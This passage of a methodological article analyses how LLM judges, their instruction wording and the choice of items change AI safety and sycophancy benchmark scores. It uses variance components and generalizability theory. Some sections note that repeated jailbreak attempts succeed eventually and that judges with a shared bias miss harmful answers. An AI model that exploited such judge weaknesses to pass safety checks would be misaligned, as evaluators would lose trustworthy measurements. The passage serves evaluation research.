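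Averaging also hides a robustness risk, since an attacker can keep trying and needs only one harmful answer. Larsen found at least one fully compliant answer for 454 combinations of model and request. He estimated that an attacker would get such an answer within five tries for 69% of these combinations.

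## How much of a safety score comes from the judge?

The judge can account for most of the uncertainty in a reported rate of harmful or sycophantic answers, but it usually has less effect on which model looks safest. In the comparison of five benchmarks' scoring procedures, the share of the same answers labeled unsafe ranged from 12% to 97%. The procedures differed in the judge, its instructions and the definition of harm all at once, so finding out which of these matters requires separating their effects on the labels.

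### Four kinds of variation

The equation for one score had a term J for the judge's strictness and terms for the judge's interactions with target models and items. Most judges are language models that follow written instructions, so a fuller equation also needs a term, C, for the wording of those instructions.

| Kind of variation | What happens | Variance component |
|---|---|---|
| Overall strictness | One judge labels more answers harmful than another, whichever model wrote them | σ²(J) |
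| Disagreement about particular answers | Two judges find equally many harmful answers, but not the same ones | σ²(IJ), or σ²(TJ) if it depends on the target model |
| Sensitivity to instructions | Labels change when someone rewords the judge's instructions | σ²(C) if all judges react alike, σ²(JC) if they react differently |
| Rerun noise | A judge labels the same answer twice under the same instructions and changes its label | Part of σ²(E) |

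Two judges can be equally strict and still disagree often. Suppose each labels 20 of 100 answers harmful, but they have only 10 of those answers in common. They agree on 80 answers, 10 harmful and 70 harmless. If they had picked their 20 answers at random, they would still agree on about 68, because 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts this chance agreement:

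κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is 0.12/0.32, or 0.38, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Differences in strictness, disagreement about particular answers and rerun noise all lower κ, so it is not a variance component.

### The AILuminate decomposition

Messing estimated several of these components for the safety benchmark AILuminate. Four target models each responded to 36 prompts, which left 141 answers after three refusals were dropped. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labeled each answer safe or unsafe under five wordings of their instructions and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. The total was 50,760 labels.

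The table compares shares of the variance of a single label with shares of the variance of the benchmark average, which is the overall safe rate. The two "about 1%" entries are calculated from the other figures, and the table leaves out some small components.

| Source | Share for one label | Number averaged over | Share for the benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | about 1% | 3 | 43.8% |
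| Items | 18% | 141 | 20.8% |
| Judge × item | 44% | 423 | 16.7% |
| Judge × instructions | about 1% | 15 | 12.4% |
| Rerun noise | 28% | 50,760 | under 0.5% |

The largest source of variance in a single label is the judges' disagreement about particular answers, and their overall strictness hardly matters. Over 141 answers, that disagreement mostly averages out, while a difference in strictness affects all of them. The three terms that involve judges account for 73% of the variance in the benchmark average. This share stays between 68% and 83% when any one judge is left out, so no single judge is responsible for the result.

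Messing treats the three judges as fixed, so the 43.8% describes only these three. If they were a random sample, the interval formula for three levels would give a range of about 17% to 97% for the share for strictness alone.

The target models do not have their own row because an item in this analysis is a prompt together with one model's answer. If one target model gives more unsafe answers than the others, the difference counts as variance between items. Messing also notes that the analysis leaves out any interaction between target model and judge. The shares therefore describe uncertainty about the overall safe rate and cannot show how much the choice of judge would change a comparison of the four models. Anand wanted to compare systems, and so made the system the object of measurement.

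The judges were unanimous on most answers and disagreed on a small group of borderline ones. Using more capable judges did not resolve the disagreement. Messing had nine judges label 24 of the answers and measured how much of the variance of a single label came from the judge-item interaction, meaning differences between judges that vary from answer to answer. The share was 61% among three leading commercial models, 28% among three open-weight models and 24% among the original three judges. The exact figures are unreliable because each group had only three judges and 24 answers, but they don't suggest that disagreement comes mainly from weak judges.

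### One judge with twelve sets of instructions

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept the judge model fixed and changed only its instructions. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests from HarmBench once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled the same answers under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behavior.

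Zhang varied whether the instructions told the judge to check each claim in an answer separately or make one overall assessment, and whether they gave the judge an expert persona. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations. The table gives the lowest and highest share of answers labeled harmful for each target model, with swings calculated from unrounded rates.

| Target model | Lowest rate (%) | Highest rate (%) | Swing (points) | Largest swing from rewording alone |
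|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Most of the swing came from wordings that Zhang intended to be equivalent. The planned differences changed the average rate by only 2 or 3 points. The third wording gave the highest average rate in all four combinations and averaged 17.0% overall, compared with 11.0% and 8.4% for the other two. Its persona versions call the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of an AI safety evaluator, but the job title can't fully explain the higher rate, because the versions without a persona show the same pattern.

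Swings tend to grow as the number of wordings increases, so the next table gives variance components instead. These were calculated from Zhang's published rates with the mean-square method.

| Source | Variance component | Share | Typical size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target models | 77 | 72% | 8.8 |
| Instructions | 16 | 15% | 4.0 |
| Interaction and noise | 13 | 12% | 3.6 |

With one set of instructions, the coefficient for ranking models is 0.85 and the one for checking a pass mark is 0.72. Both are calculated as if the 12 sets were independent, although they are variations on three wordings. The interaction between model and instructions is large because stricter instructions barely affect a model with few borderline answers, such as GPT-4.1, but add more than 20 points to DeepSeek V3's rate.

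The models' rankings changed less than their harmful rates. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs in the same order under two sets of instructions minus the share in the opposite order. It averaged 0.89, which for six models means that fewer than one of the 15 pairs changed places on average. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every set of instructions. But GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places between at least two sets in 84% of Zhang's bootstrap samples of the requests.

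Changing the judge's instructions mainly affected the results for copyright requests. Across the 12 sets of instructions, the rate for copyright varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4 and harassment stayed at zero. The overall rate, averaged over the six models, varied by about 12 points. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench's requests, and the other categories together could have contributed at most about 3 of those 12 points. An evaluator who left out copyright would therefore have found the judge much less sensitive to its instructions. Judges may disagree more about copyright because it is harder to say when a paraphrase of a protected text becomes harmful.

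Zhang also tried three judges but gave them different instructions, so the effects of judge and wording are partly confounded. GLM-5 received all the third wordings and labeled 14.2% of answers harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2 each received some of the other wordings and labeled 7.9% and 8.6% harmful, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had labeled 17.0% harmful with the third wordings, so GLM-5 was the more lenient of the two when their instructions matched. The average tau fell to 0.74 in this experiment, which suggests that changing the judge as well as the wording makes rankings less stable.

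### Do judges follow the stated policy?

A judge's labels should stay the same when someone rewords its instructions and change when someone changes the standard. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested both on judges that read a written safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then label the record safe or unsafe.

They reworded the policy in three ways: by restructuring sentences, substituting synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators checked that the meaning stayed the same. Because labels can also change by chance, Weng and colleagues repeated the original prompt and calculated

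excess flips = share of labels that change after a rewrite − share that change between reruns

In a separate test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks.

| Judge | Changed between reruns (%) | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, moved exceptions | Changed from strict to lenient policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
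| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

Weng and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. For every judge, the lenient policy changed more than four times as many labels as the equivalent rewrites did beyond rerun noise. All but one of the 516 labels that changed under the lenient policy went from unsafe to safe, as they should. The results do show that four judges changed some labels for no good reason, although for GPT-5.4-mini the overall excess over rerun noise could be due to chance.

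Equivalent rewrites of cases with clear human labels made up 18% to 43% of all the label changes that Weng and colleagues analyzed for the first four judges. That share includes rerun noise, which explains how GPT-5.6-sol could have 31% even though rewording caused no excess flips. Among these clear cases alone, the four smaller judges still had 2.7 to 6.5 points of excess flips.

When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers, 2.5% to 10.5% of labels changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. An evaluator who updated only the policy's header could therefore make a set of agents look less safe.

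### Judges of sycophancy

Sycophancy is also hard to judge because an answer can be partly sycophantic. In one test condition in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), a DeepSeek judge labeled 6.7% of answers sycophantic, while GPT-4o-mini labeled 35.3% of the same answers that way. The judges seemed to treat hedged answers differently, since an answer that neither endorses nor rejects a false claim could count as harmless or as partial agreement. Part of the gap also came from errors by GPT-4o-mini, which labeled 11.6% of answers about objective facts as both correct and supportive of the misconception, a contradiction the other judges almost never produced.

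Most disagreements are less extreme. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), four judges gave the same verdict on 70% of 300 conversations, and pairs of judges disagreed on 10% to 22%. In Islam and colleagues' study of image-reasoning models, the two main judges disagreed about some part of the label in 23% of single-turn cases and 20% of multi-turn cases.

How much the judge matters also depends on the test. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges of 50 debates and 50 conversations based on a false presupposition. The choice of judge mattered little for the debates, but the two judges agreed only weakly on the false-presupposition conversations.

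Several studies find that language models judging sycophancy agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o matched the majority of three annotators on 81.5% of 300 answers (κ = 0.63), while the annotators agreed with each other on 75.2%. This comparison favors the judge, because a majority label is less noisy than one person's label. *FIGS* (2026) made a fairer comparison by also scoring individual annotators against a combined human label. On its validation set, both of its judges agreed with that label more closely than any annotator did. On a separate test set, the judges did about as well as a typical annotator.

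*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) explains how a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other. If two raters are correct with probabilities a and b, and their errors are independent, they agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A judge that is right 93% of the time would agree with a person who is right 84% of the time in about 79% of cases, while two such people would agree with each other in only about 73%. The judge's high agreement with people could therefore mean that it is more accurate than they are, but a bias they share would produce the same result.

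### Why agreement does not show accuracy

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are harmful, and three judges rate 18%, 20% and 22% of them as harmful. Because the judges differ little, the standard error of their average is only 1.2 points, but the average is 10 points too low.

A variance analysis cannot detect this error, because a bias b common to every judge becomes part of the overall average:

X = (μ + b) + T + J + …

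The expected squared error of the average score is

b² + σ²(J)/n

plus the usual terms for items and noise. In the example, b² is 100 and σ²(J)/n is 4/3. Adding judges with the same bias shrinks only the second number.

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) shows that judges of AI tutors can share a bias. Its authors reviewed all 530 cases on which two judges disagreed and decided that 520 were sycophantic, so the more lenient label was nearly always wrong. They also reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases on which the judges agreed, and found 10 in which both had passed an answer the authors considered sycophantic. Looking only at disagreements would have missed those 10 cases.

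Newer judges can miss the same harmful answers. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) examined ten answers that human annotators considered harmful but that a safety judge called Jev had confidently labeled safe. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, the same one. GPT-5.6-sol caught eight of the nine harmful answers that Jev was unsure about, so it was not generally poor at the task. The sample is small, and some of the human labels could be wrong, since one annotator's view decided most of the disagreements.

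Voting does little to correct such errors. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose the reference answer in 71% of safety comparisons on average, but their majority vote matched it in only 68%. On general comparisons, where their accuracy was 92%, all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

Disagreement is still a useful warning that a label may be wrong. Messing compared judges' labels with those of nine people on 50 answers about political institutions. The judges matched the human majority every time on the third of answers whose labels varied least across judges, instructions and temperatures, but only 55% of the time on the third whose labels varied most. Agreement was a better sign of accuracy in that study than it was for the tutors, and only human labels could show this.

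### What human labels add

Researchers can use human labels to estimate how often a judge misses harmful answers and how often it flags harmless ones. These errors can partly cancel out in an overall rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated evaluators with human labels on 1,040 answers to jailbreak attempts. The table shows four of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | Successful attacks missed | Failed attacks counted | Successes reported |
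|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | | | 48 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 33 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 58 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 65 |
| Phrase matching | 7 | 27 | 68 |

OpenAI Moderation came closest of the four to the correct total, although it found only 13 of the 48 successful attacks. Someone who checked only the overall rate would have chosen it, even though its agreement with the human labels was the lowest of all eight evaluators (κ = 0.21).

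If a judge flags a share s of the harmful answers and a share f of the harmless ones, then a model whose true harmful rate is p gets a reported rate of

r = sp + f(1 − p)

Human labels give estimates of s and f, and the evaluator can then solve for the true rate:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 186 of 200 answers, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had missed harm. The paper concludes that its reported harmful rates are slightly too low. But the 200 answers consisted of 100 that the judge had labeled unsafe and 100 that it had labeled safe, so 13% of its safe labels were wrong. If that percentage holds generally, a model with a reported harmful rate of 10% has a true rate of about

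0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.13 = 22%

An agreement rate of 93% can therefore hide an error that more than halves the reported rate.

Human labels also vary. Annotators of sycophancy agreed 75% of the time, and people can share a bias. Comparing a judge with human labels shows how far it departs from a chosen standard, but the choice of standard still needs to be justified. Zhang's experiment had no human labels, so it shows that the 12 sets of instructions lead to different judgments, but not which set is most accurate.

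Evaluators often choose a judge by how well its scores correlate with human scores, but correlation doesn't measure differences in strictness, which can be large. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 11 judges of student essays and found that their average scores differed 8 to 15 times as much as those of two trained human raters.

### Do rankings survive?

The usual reply to these findings is that developers mostly want to compare models, and that rankings often stay the same when the rates change. In the equation for r, if s and f are the same for every model and s is larger than f, then r rises whenever p does, so a judge can report the wrong rate for every model and still rank the models correctly.

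Several safety studies fit this pattern. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), two judges labeled 53.6% and 50.0% of 15,822 answers to Bengali prompts unsafe, and their rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.98. *KSAFE-MM* (2026) used two judges to test 12 models that process text and images. On one of its two sets of prompts, the average unsafe rate was 30.9% when an "unsafe" label from either judge was enough and 13.8% when both judges had to label the answer unsafe. The most and least vulnerable models were the same under either rule. In *UniSAFE* (2026), three judges and a group of human annotators all ranked the models in the same order.

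Rankings are less stable among models with similar scores. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked their 13 models under different combinations of prompts and scorers. Models at the extremes mostly kept their places, and the largest changes were among those in the middle. Zhang found the same pattern. Developers often need to choose between models with similar scores, so a high correlation across the whole list can mislead them.

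Rankings can also be wrong when a judge's error rates differ between target models (the interaction σ²(TJ)). In Kim and colleagues' tests with known answers, a judge that made the same mistake as a target model marked the wrong answer as correct. The judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, and some also favored models from their own developer. If judges of safety behave similarly, a model that makes the same mistakes as its judge will look safer than it is.

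Even when two models keep the same ranking, the size of the gap between them can change, and so can whether a model meets a fixed standard. In Zhang's data, DeepSeek V3 always had a higher harmful rate than GPT-4.1, but the gap ranged from about 10 to 32 percentage points. DeepSeek V3 would have met a limit of 20% harmful answers with only three of the 12 sets of instructions.

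## Why do studies disagree about which source matters most?

Two safety studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers about which source matters most, but both can be right because they tested different models, averaged different numbers of answers and calculated different quantities. In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, the terms that involve judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the benchmark average. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian safety audit in which the target model mattered more than the judge.

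### The Norwegian safety audit

Gautam and colleagues built a tool to compare models for uses that have no labeled safety benchmark, such as Norwegian public services. One language model, the auditor, plays the user and probes a second, the target, for unsafe behavior over several turns. A third, the judge, then rates the conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The score is the average rating over eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios, rescaled to 0 to 100.

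All the models came from the Qwen3.5 family and had 4, 9, 35 or 122 billion parameters. The six targets were the three smaller sizes, each in a safety-trained version and a version with its refusals removed. All four sizes served as auditors and judges, but only for targets no larger than themselves. Each combination had ten reruns.

The table shows how strongly the score depended on each role. The measure is partial η² (eta squared), which runs from 0 to 1.

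| Role | All six targets | Safety-trained targets only | Targets without refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The target has the largest figure in every column, which Gautam and colleagues take as evidence that the audit mainly responds to the target. In the analysis with all six targets, the target's 95% interval (0.41 to 0.62) lies above the intervals for the auditor and the judge, which overlap too much to rank those two. But the judge's figure ranges from 0.25 to 0.69 across the three analyses, although all three used the same set of judges.

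### How much the tested levels differ

A source accounts for more variance when its levels differ more. Half of the audit's target models had lost their refusals, which could explain why the target accounted for so much of the variance. Gautam and colleagues checked this by analyzing the two kinds of target separately, and the target still accounted for more variance than any other source.

The judges also differed greatly. Of the failures GPT-5 rated as serious, the smallest judge rated 44% as minor or as passes, while the two largest did so for about 10%. A study without the weakest judges might therefore have found a smaller judge effect. Adding just one model, GPT-5, as both an auditor and a judge raised the auditor's figure from 0.28 to 0.39 and lowered the judge's from 0.25 to 0.18.

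The four-model grid shows how much the shares can change. Suppose the laboratory replaces recipe 2 with recipe 3, which lowers refusal much less.

| Refusal rate (%) | Recipe 1 | Recipe 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 90 | 86 | 88 |
| Base model B | 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Mean | 85 | 79 | 82 |

The same arithmetic as before divides the variance as follows.

| Source | Recipes 1 and 2 | Recipes 1 and 3 |
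|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100 (29%) | 36 (78%) |
| Recipe | 225 (64%) | 9 (20%) |
| Interaction | 25 (7%) | 1 (2%) |
| Total | 350 | 46 |

The base model's share rises from 29% to 78%, although neither base model has changed. The variance due to the base model falls, because A and B differ by 30 points under recipe 2 but only 14 under recipe 3. Its share still rises because the variance due to the recipe falls much more.

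Real studies depend on their samples in the same way. Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much a model's unsafe rate changed when they swapped the scoring procedure and, separately, the set of prompts. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for scorers and 9.9 for prompt sets, but scorers mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models. The gap was widest for models with their refusals removed and models fine-tuned for a particular field, and narrower for ordinary assistants. The choice of prompts also affected how much the unsafe rate varied across scorers. The standard deviation across scorers averaged 19.7 points on HarmEval's prompts, which its developers had filtered for toxic language, and 10.7 on StrongREJECT's, which are requests for specific information.

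The judge's share of the variance ranged even more widely in a study outside safety. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had four judges score texts in 27 languages under nine prompting strategies. The judge accounted for 44% of the variance in scores for summaries, 0.6% for translations and 9% for all tasks combined. The figure for translations was low partly because one dataset contained machine translations of varying quality, while the other translation datasets contained human-written references. Without that dataset, the judge's share for translations rose to 5%, and the share for language fell from 33% to 3%. A judge's share tends to be small when the texts differ a lot.

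Dropping one benchmark can have a similar effect. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organize a model's work into several calls. The generalizability coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. Without the sycophancy benchmark, it was 0.58.

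### Which wordings are admissible?

An evaluator also decides which levels to include in the study. Messing tested four wordings of the instructions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge because it has an answer key. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and the terms involving wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the benchmark average.

A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the wording share from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded this wording because the study allowed only wordings that keep the answer format the same.

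In generalizability theory, this decision defines the universe of admissible observations. The 2.7% figure applies to careful rewordings that leave the task unchanged. The 70% figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know how far a formatting mistake could distort a score. Neither figure measures how sensitive language models are to wording in general.

### What counts as an item, and how many are averaged?

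The AILuminate analysis could not have found that the target model matters most, because it counted differences between target models as differences between items.

The Norwegian audit, by contrast, averaged the same eight scenarios into every score, so it has no estimate of how much of the variation comes from the items. Gautam and colleagues explain that estimating how much results vary between sets of scenarios would have required far more sets and runs than they could manage. Their figures therefore leave out any uncertainty from the choice of scenarios.

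The number of items averaged also affects each source's share. Judges' strictness reached its 44% share in AILuminate only because Messing averaged over 141 answers. With only eight answers, the variance from items and from judges' disagreements about them would have been about 18 times as large. If the other components were unchanged, strictness would have accounted for only 5% or 6%, and all the judge terms together would have fallen from 73% to less than half.

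Gringras also reports results at two levels. The choice of benchmark explained 15% of the variation in single outcomes. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for more than half of the random variance in the averages for each combination of conditions. A reader could conclude from the first figure that benchmarks matter moderately and from the second that a model's safety depends heavily on the benchmark.

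### Fixed or random judges

The AILuminate data can give three different shares for judges' strictness, depending on which judges the conclusion should cover.

Messing reports 43.8%, based on the average squared distance of the three judges from their mean. An analyst who treats the judges as a random sample would divide the sum of the squared distances by two instead of three, for the same reason as in the REML example. That increases the judge variance component by half and raises its share to about 54%.

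An evaluator who will always use the same three judges can leave out the term for judge strictness, because the panel's average strictness never changes. Strictness then has a share of zero, and items become the largest source. Messing notes that the study's intervals are wider than necessary for a fixed panel, because they allow for new judges.

Gautam and colleagues' figures apply only to the models they tested. Their bootstrap resampled the results but kept the same targets, auditors and judges, so the intervals do not show how much the figures would change with other models.

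### Three ways to calculate a share

Even with the same data and the same view of the judges, studies can report different measures. Ordinary η² divides a source's sum of squares by the total:

η² = SS(source) / SS(total)

Partial η² leaves the other sources out of the denominator:

partial η² = SS(source) / [SS(source) + SS(residual)]

Calculating a share from variance components requires first subtracting noise and adjusting for the number of levels, as in the example of ten models and four judges. The table shows all three measures for that example.

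| Source | Sum of squares | η² | Partial η² | Share of variance components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 3,780 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 54% |
| Judges | 1,980 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 35% |
| Residual | 540 | 0.09 | | 11% |

The η² column adds up to 1, but the partial η² values for models and judges add up to 1.66. Partial η² compares each source only with the residual, so several sources can have values close to 1 if the residual is small. In the Norwegian audit, the three partial η² values for safety-trained targets add up to 2.28. The judge's partial η² of 0.69 therefore does not mean that judges accounted for 69% of the variance.

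Partial η² can be converted into an approximate ordinary share. If a source's partial η² is q, its sum of squares is q/(1 − q) times the residual. The judge's partial η² is 0.69, so its sum of squares is 0.69/0.31, or about 2.2, times the residual. Calculating this ratio for each role and dividing by the sum gives the following shares. They are approximate because the design was unbalanced, with the weaker auditors and judges missing for the larger targets.

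| Source | All six targets | Safety-trained targets only |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 38% | 50% |
| Auditor | 14% | 23% |
| Judge | 12% | 18% |
| Residual | 36% | 8% |

The judge's share rises by about half, from 12% to 18%, while its partial η² nearly triples. Most of the jump in partial η² comes from the smaller residual. The analysis had no interaction terms, so any interaction became part of the residual. Stronger auditors lowered the scores of safety-trained targets but barely affected targets without refusals, whose scores were already near the minimum. Including only safety-trained targets removes that difference, which is probably why the residual shrank.

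Partial η² can also stay the same when the ordinary share changes a lot. If the interaction in the four-model grid counts as the residual, the recipe's partial η² is 225/250 = 0.90 with recipes 1 and 2, and 9/10 = 0.90 with recipes 1 and 3, but its ordinary share falls from 64% with the first pair to 20% with the second.

Which source matters most also depends on the outcome measured, not only on the formula. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of models' answers but only 4% of the variance in fluency, which in creativity tests usually means the number of ideas. In the 150-model experiment, the data recipe's share similarly differed between jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

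### Is an analysis of variance an analysis of causes?

Even a precise share might not measure how much a source causes. The best-known version of this objection comes from genetics. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), Lewontin criticizes common uses of heritability, the share of a trait's variance associated with genetic differences.

Lewontin points out that if two people each lay bricks for a wall, counting the bricks shows how much each contributed, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, no comparison of mortar with bricks can divide the credit. Credit for refusal can't be divided either when pretraining teaches a model what a dangerous request looks like and post-training teaches it to decline such requests.

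Researchers often respond by dividing the variance among individuals instead of the trait. Lewontin argues that this changes the question, and that the answer depends on which genotypes and environments occur in the population and how common they are. He thinks researchers should study the norm of reaction, a table of the trait each genotype develops in each environment. The grid of refusal rates by base model and recipe is such a table, and the variance shares leave out most of its information.

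One of Lewontin's examples shows that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. The same thing happens in the new grid. With recipes 1 and 3, the total variance is 46, of which the recipe accounts for 9. Using recipe 3 for every model removes the recipe's share but raises the total to 49, because A3 refuses 86% of requests and B3 refuses 72%, each 7 points from their mean.

Lewontin allows one exception, which is when the effects add up. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, and the analysis can recover it. A small interaction is weak evidence that the effects add up, because interactions that appear over a wider range of environments may not show up in a study of similar ones. In the grid, for example, the interaction is 2% of the variance with the mild recipe 3 and 7% with recipe 2.

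A large share also doesn't show that a behavior is hard to change. A trait with a heritability of 100% can change completely in a new environment. Likewise, if a laboratory gives all its base models the same post-training, differences in refusal come only from the base models and chance. New post-training could still change how often every model refuses.

Shares of variance within groups also can't explain differences between groups. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, describe Lewontin's example of two populations in which all the variation within each is genetic but the difference between them is entirely environmental. The same could happen with two companies if each used a single post-training recipe for all its base models. The base model would account for nearly all the variance within each company, while the gap between the companies could come entirely from their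 recipes.

### What crossed experiments can show

Lewontin's objection is strongest for human populations, where nobody can test the same genotype in many environments. He acknowledges that researchers can do this with cloned or inbred plants and animals. Shen and Feldman describe a later experiment in which Lewontin and Anand Gupta raised fruit fly strains at different temperatures and found that the strains responded differently.

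Researchers can give exact copies of a base model different post-training recipes. If they apply every recipe to every base model, the choice of recipe cannot depend on the base model. The two may be linked in released assistants. For example, a developer might give more safety training to a base model that complies too readily with harmful requests, which would hide a real difference between base models. When researchers can't test every combination, they can assign recipes at random, which removes this link on average.

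On a common view of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first while keeping other relevant conditions the same would change the second. By this standard, a crossed experiment identifies causes. Replacing recipe 1 with recipe 2 lowers refusal by 20 points on A and 40 points on B, apart from chance differences between training runs and answers. The average drop of 30 points is also a causal effect, just as a drug has an average effect even if it helps some patients more than others.

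When several judges rate the same stored answers, differences between their ratings must come from the judges, including random variation between runs of the same judge. Gautam and colleagues had judges of different sizes rate the same conversations, so their study supports causal conclusions about those judges. However, the weaker judges never rated the largest target models, so comparisons that include those missing combinations must assume that the effects of judge and target add together.

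This reply to Lewontin supports claims about the effects of particular replacements, but it does not make a percentage apply to other base models, recipes or judges. Even a perfectly randomized experiment would attribute 29% to the base model with recipes 1 and 2, and 78% with recipes 1 and 3.

### What a percentage allows one to say

The recipe's 64% in the original grid describes only those four target models, weighted equally. Because the grid is crossed, we can also say that changing the recipe had a larger average effect (30 points) than changing the base model (20 points). The 64% does not mean that post-training usually matters more than pretraining.

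A factor can also explain a small percentage of the variation and still have an effect that matters in practice. In Gringras's study, the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in individual outcomes, but one of the three scaffolds lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. That scaffold was one of four test conditions, so the drop adds only about 0.001 to the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which can be up to 0.25. The average also hides opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy benchmark, the same scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

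The two studies no longer conflict once these limits are stated. In AILuminate, differences in strictness among three commercial judges added more uncertainty to an average over 141 answers than differences among the answers did. In the Norwegian audit, the score depended more on which of six Qwen targets was tested, half of them without refusals, than on which of four Qwen auditors or judges was used.

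## How should a safety evaluation be designed in light of these results?

Averaging reduces the error from a source, such as the choice of judge, only if the evaluation samples that source more than once. Adding a thousand harmful requests does not show how a different judge would have labeled the answers. A good design therefore takes more samples from the sources that add most to the error of the final score. A D study can identify those sources before evaluators run the full test.

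Which sources of variation count as error depends on the claim being tested. An auditor who certifies one finished model doesn't need to repeat its pretraining, because nobody will deploy the model that a second run would produce. A developer who wants to know which of two data recipes is safer needs several training runs of each.

### The D-study formula

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate one model's refusal rate. The model answers n(I) requests, each under n(W) wordings of a shared introductory sentence, and n(J) judges label the answers. With n(R) reruns of each combination, the variance of the average is

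σ²(I)/n(I) + σ²(W)/n(W) + σ²(J)/n(J) + σ²(IW)/[n(I)n(W)] + σ²(IJ)/[n(I)n(J)] + σ²(WJ)/[n(W)n(J)] + σ²(E)/[n(I)n(W)n(J)n(R)]

The formula divides each component by the number of levels averaged over, and each interaction by the number of combinations. The last term assumes that each label is for a new answer. If several judges label the same stored answer, adding judges does not reduce the noise from the target model's randomness. Messing uses a similar formula with extra terms for temperature.

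The variance components below are invented, for a model that refuses 80% of requests. They are in squared percentage points and add up to 1,600, the variance of a yes-or-no label at that rate.

| Source | Component |
|---|---|
| Items | 700 |
| Shared wordings | 9 |
| Judges | 36 |
| Item × wording | 100 |
| Item × judge | 255 |
| Wording × judge | 0 |
| Rerun noise | 500 |

The evaluator has a small design with 300 labels and can afford 1,200. The table compares ways of spending the larger budget.

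| Design | Items | Wordings | Judges | Reruns | Variance | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small design | 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.2 | 7.1 |
| More items | 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 46.3 | 6.8 |
| More reruns | 300 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 48.9 | 7.0 |
| More wordings | 300 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 41.9 | 6.5 |
| More judges | 300 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 21.3 | 4.6 |
| More wordings and judges | 300 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 25.8 | 5.1 |

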